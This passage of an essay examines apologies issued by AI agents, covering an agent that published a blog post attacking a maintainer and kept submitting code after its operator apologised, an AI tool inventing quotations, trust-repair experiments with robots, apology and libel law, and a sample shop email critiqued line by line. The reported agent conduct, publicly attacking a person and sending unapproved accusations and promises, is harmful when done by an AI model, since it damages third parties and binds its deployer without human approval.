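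The blog post attacking Shambaugh stayed online after the apology. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked directly to its blog. The agent kept submitting code to other projects. In this case the agent could probably have repaired some of the damage itself, since it ran the blog and could have taken the post down or put a correction at the top.

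Shambaugh got a different kind of apology the same week, from a reporter at Ars Technica. The outlet had covered his story using quotations that an AI tool had made up. It admitted this, and the reporter took responsibility. Shambaugh still wanted a clearer explanation of the retraction, but he said the episode showed the system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with. MJ Rathbun's operator also apologised but stayed anonymous, so people did not know whom to be unhappy with in that case.

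### Prompt or empty

People who favour automatic apologies can point to the months when Services Australia heard nothing. Companies delay apologies because lawyers want to check them and managers hope the problem will go away. An agent has no career to protect and can write to everyone affected within a minute. For small wrongs, speed may be most of what people want. Even the sceptical *Chatbot apologies* accepts that rote apologies may have some value as politeness, and that apologising for minor offences stops them from becoming lasting grievances.

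The paper objects to anything more serious. A full apology requires believing that you did wrong and intending to act differently, and the paper argues that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. Many also keep no memory between conversations, so a chatbot that promises to do better won't remember the promise in the next one. If it does perform better later, that isn't because of a decision it expressed in the apology.

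The objection can be tested without settling whether language models have beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Companies don't feel regret either, and few people would call OpenAI's apology meaningless for that reason. Kwon could speak for the company and answer questions, and OpenAI could change its procedures. An automatic message can have some of this authority if the company has decided in advance what it will accept responsibility for. Some British train operators, for example, automatically compensate certain passengers when a train is late. Nobody at these companies feels sorry about each delay, but the companies have accepted responsibility for lateness and set money aside.

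So an apology in the agent's own name is much more open to the charge that it is empty. It can also draw attention away from the people responsible. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* criticises headlines that reported Grok's text as an apology, and Techdirt complains that newsrooms treated it as an admission by xAI when there was no sign that the company thought anything had gone wrong. If the supermarket's email ended "Our AI assistant is deeply sorry", a customer might imagine that the assistant felt remorse and not think to ask who gave it the mailing list.

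### What apologies do to trust

Experiments on apologies by machines mostly measure whether people trust the machine again. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested a robot guide on 319 people in a virtual office. After making a mistake, the robot apologised or promised to do better, either immediately or when it next asked people to follow it, during an emergency. Both messages could restore trust when given during the emergency, but neither worked immediately after the mistake. Sending an automatic apology quickly may therefore do little for the sender's reputation, even if the apology contains urgent safety information.

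How people respond to an apology also depends on its content. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people recruited online compared rote, explanatory and empathic apologies from chatbots. They generally preferred explanatory apologies, but favoured empathic ones when the chatbot had shown bias. The paper also summarises earlier studies in which machines kept more trust when they accepted responsibility, for instance by citing a fault in one of their own modules, than when they shifted the blame. One of those studies found that this was true of human-like agents, but that machine-like agents did better when they blamed their surroundings.

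Kantwon Rogers and colleagues tested a robot's apologies in *Lying About Lying* (2023). In a driving simulation, 341 people online and 20 in person took a friend to hospital while a robot assistant falsely warned them about police ahead. Afterwards the robot gave one of several replies. None fully restored trust, but a bare "I am sorry", which didn't admit the lie, worked better than the others. A company that chose its apologies by measuring customers' trust could therefore end up using ones that don't admit fault.

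Apologies also become less effective when mistakes are repeated. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot repeatedly picked the wrong box and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to improve. After three mistakes, none of these replies had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials were the least effective.

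It is less certain how this changes with the severity of the harm. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan an experiment that combines minor and severe errors with ordinary and humorous apologies. They expect humour to help after minor errors and to lose its advantage, or backfire, after severe ones, but they have no results yet.

All these participants were deciding whether to rely on a machine again, and they had lost little or nothing. The yoghurt supplier wants its customers back and doesn't have to decide whether to rely on the shop's agent, so its trust in the agent is irrelevant. An apology may even do harm if it raises people's trust in a machine that is no safer than before.

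### What an apology admits

Lawyers often advise clients not to apologise in case a court treats the apology as an admission. In England and Wales, section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology or an offer of redress does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty. The facts stated in an apology can still be evidence. If an AI agent's email states that a shop's chilled cabinet had been warm since midnight, that statement is useful evidence for a customer who fell ill, whether or not the email includes the word "sorry".

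American law is less uniform. A party's own statements are generally admissible against it. Massachusetts passed the first state apology law in 1986, and most states now have one, though many cover only health care. California's law protects expressions of sympathy to people hurt in an accident or to their families, but not an accompanying statement of fault. A Californian shop could safely write "we are sorry you were ill", but "we should have replaced that sensor" could be used against it.

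Laws that protect only expressions of sympathy may protect the wrong kind of apology. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), Jennifer Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered to settle. When the cyclist accepted responsibility, 73% were inclined to take the offer, compared with 52% when there was no apology and 35% when the cyclist expressed only sympathy. The groups were small, so the difference between 52% and 35% may be due to chance. Ontario's Apology Act of 2009 also protects apologies that admit fault, and prevents them from voiding the sender's insurance. Elsewhere, an apology can put the sender's coverage at risk, since liability policies commonly forbid customers to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent.

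An unreviewed email raises a further problem because the usual rules on admissions were written for statements by people, such as an employee speaking about their work, and the agent is not an employee. A court would more likely treat the email as the shop's own statement, sent through its own equipment, for the same reasons that make a deployer answer for what its chatbot tells customers. No court seems to have decided this. The shop would have trouble denying that the email was its statement while also claiming the protection of an apology law, since to claim that protection it would have to maintain that the apology was its own.

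The same reasoning is awkward for Crane, who presented the confession as evidence against Cursor's safeguards. PocketOS was running the agent, so a customer suing PocketOS might try to use the confession against him. The logs would be better evidence for either side.

Promises in an apology can bind the company too. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the Court of Appeal in England made a firm pay the £100 it had promised in an advertisement to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. If the supermarket's agent offers £20 to everyone who brings back a pot, a customer who does so may well have a contract, even though no manager approved the offer. A promise of £20 that asks for nothing in return is harder to enforce in England, where a contract normally needs something from both sides.

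None of this protects the shop from the supplier. Apology laws mainly cover what the sender admits about itself, but the email also contains an accusation against the supplier. English libel law offers a defence, called qualified privilege, for honest warnings that the sender has a duty to give and the readers have an interest in receiving. People who bought the yoghurt clearly have that interest, but most of the mailing list doesn't, and telling the local press would be even harder to justify.

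### The shop's email, sentence by sentence

Suppose the agent's email to the shop's 8,000 customers read: "We are sorry that our yoghurt made you ill. The supplier delivered a contaminated batch. This will never happen again. Every customer will receive £20."

The first sentence is false for nearly everyone who receives it, and it states as fact that the yoghurt caused the illness. The agent could instead send buyers the plain warning, with only the recorded facts that one customer has reported being sick and a sensor has shown a high temperature. It could also add "We are sorry for the worry" if the shop has already agreed to that wording.

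The second sentence turns the apology into an accusation. Nobody at the shop could vouch for it that morning, so it should be removed. If the shop's own cabinet was at fault, the apology would also be on behalf of the wrong company.

No one can honestly promise that it will never happen again. Farah could promise customers the test result by Friday if she has booked a test. Once somebody has approved the £40, the shop could also promise to replace the sensor.

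Offering the £20 would cost up to £160,000 in total. If the shop sold 60 pots at £1.50, refunding them would cost £90, and the shop can safely let the agent do that by itself. A larger offer to the woman who was sick should come from Ruth, who can phone her, ask how she is and listen to the answer. That call is a better apology than anything the agent could send, even if Ruth doesn't yet know what went wrong.

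If the original email has gone out and the accusation turns out to be false, the shop owes its main apology to the supplier. The agent shouldn't send that apology on its own. In England the shop can make a formal "offer of amends" under the Defamation Act 1996, which must include offers to publish a suitable correction and apology and to pay compensation. If the supplier accepts, the libel claim ends. If the supplier refuses, the offer is usually a defence, unless the shop knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false. Ruth, or a director if the sum is too large for her, would have to sign the offer. The agent can then send the correction to the same 8,000 addresses and to the newspaper.
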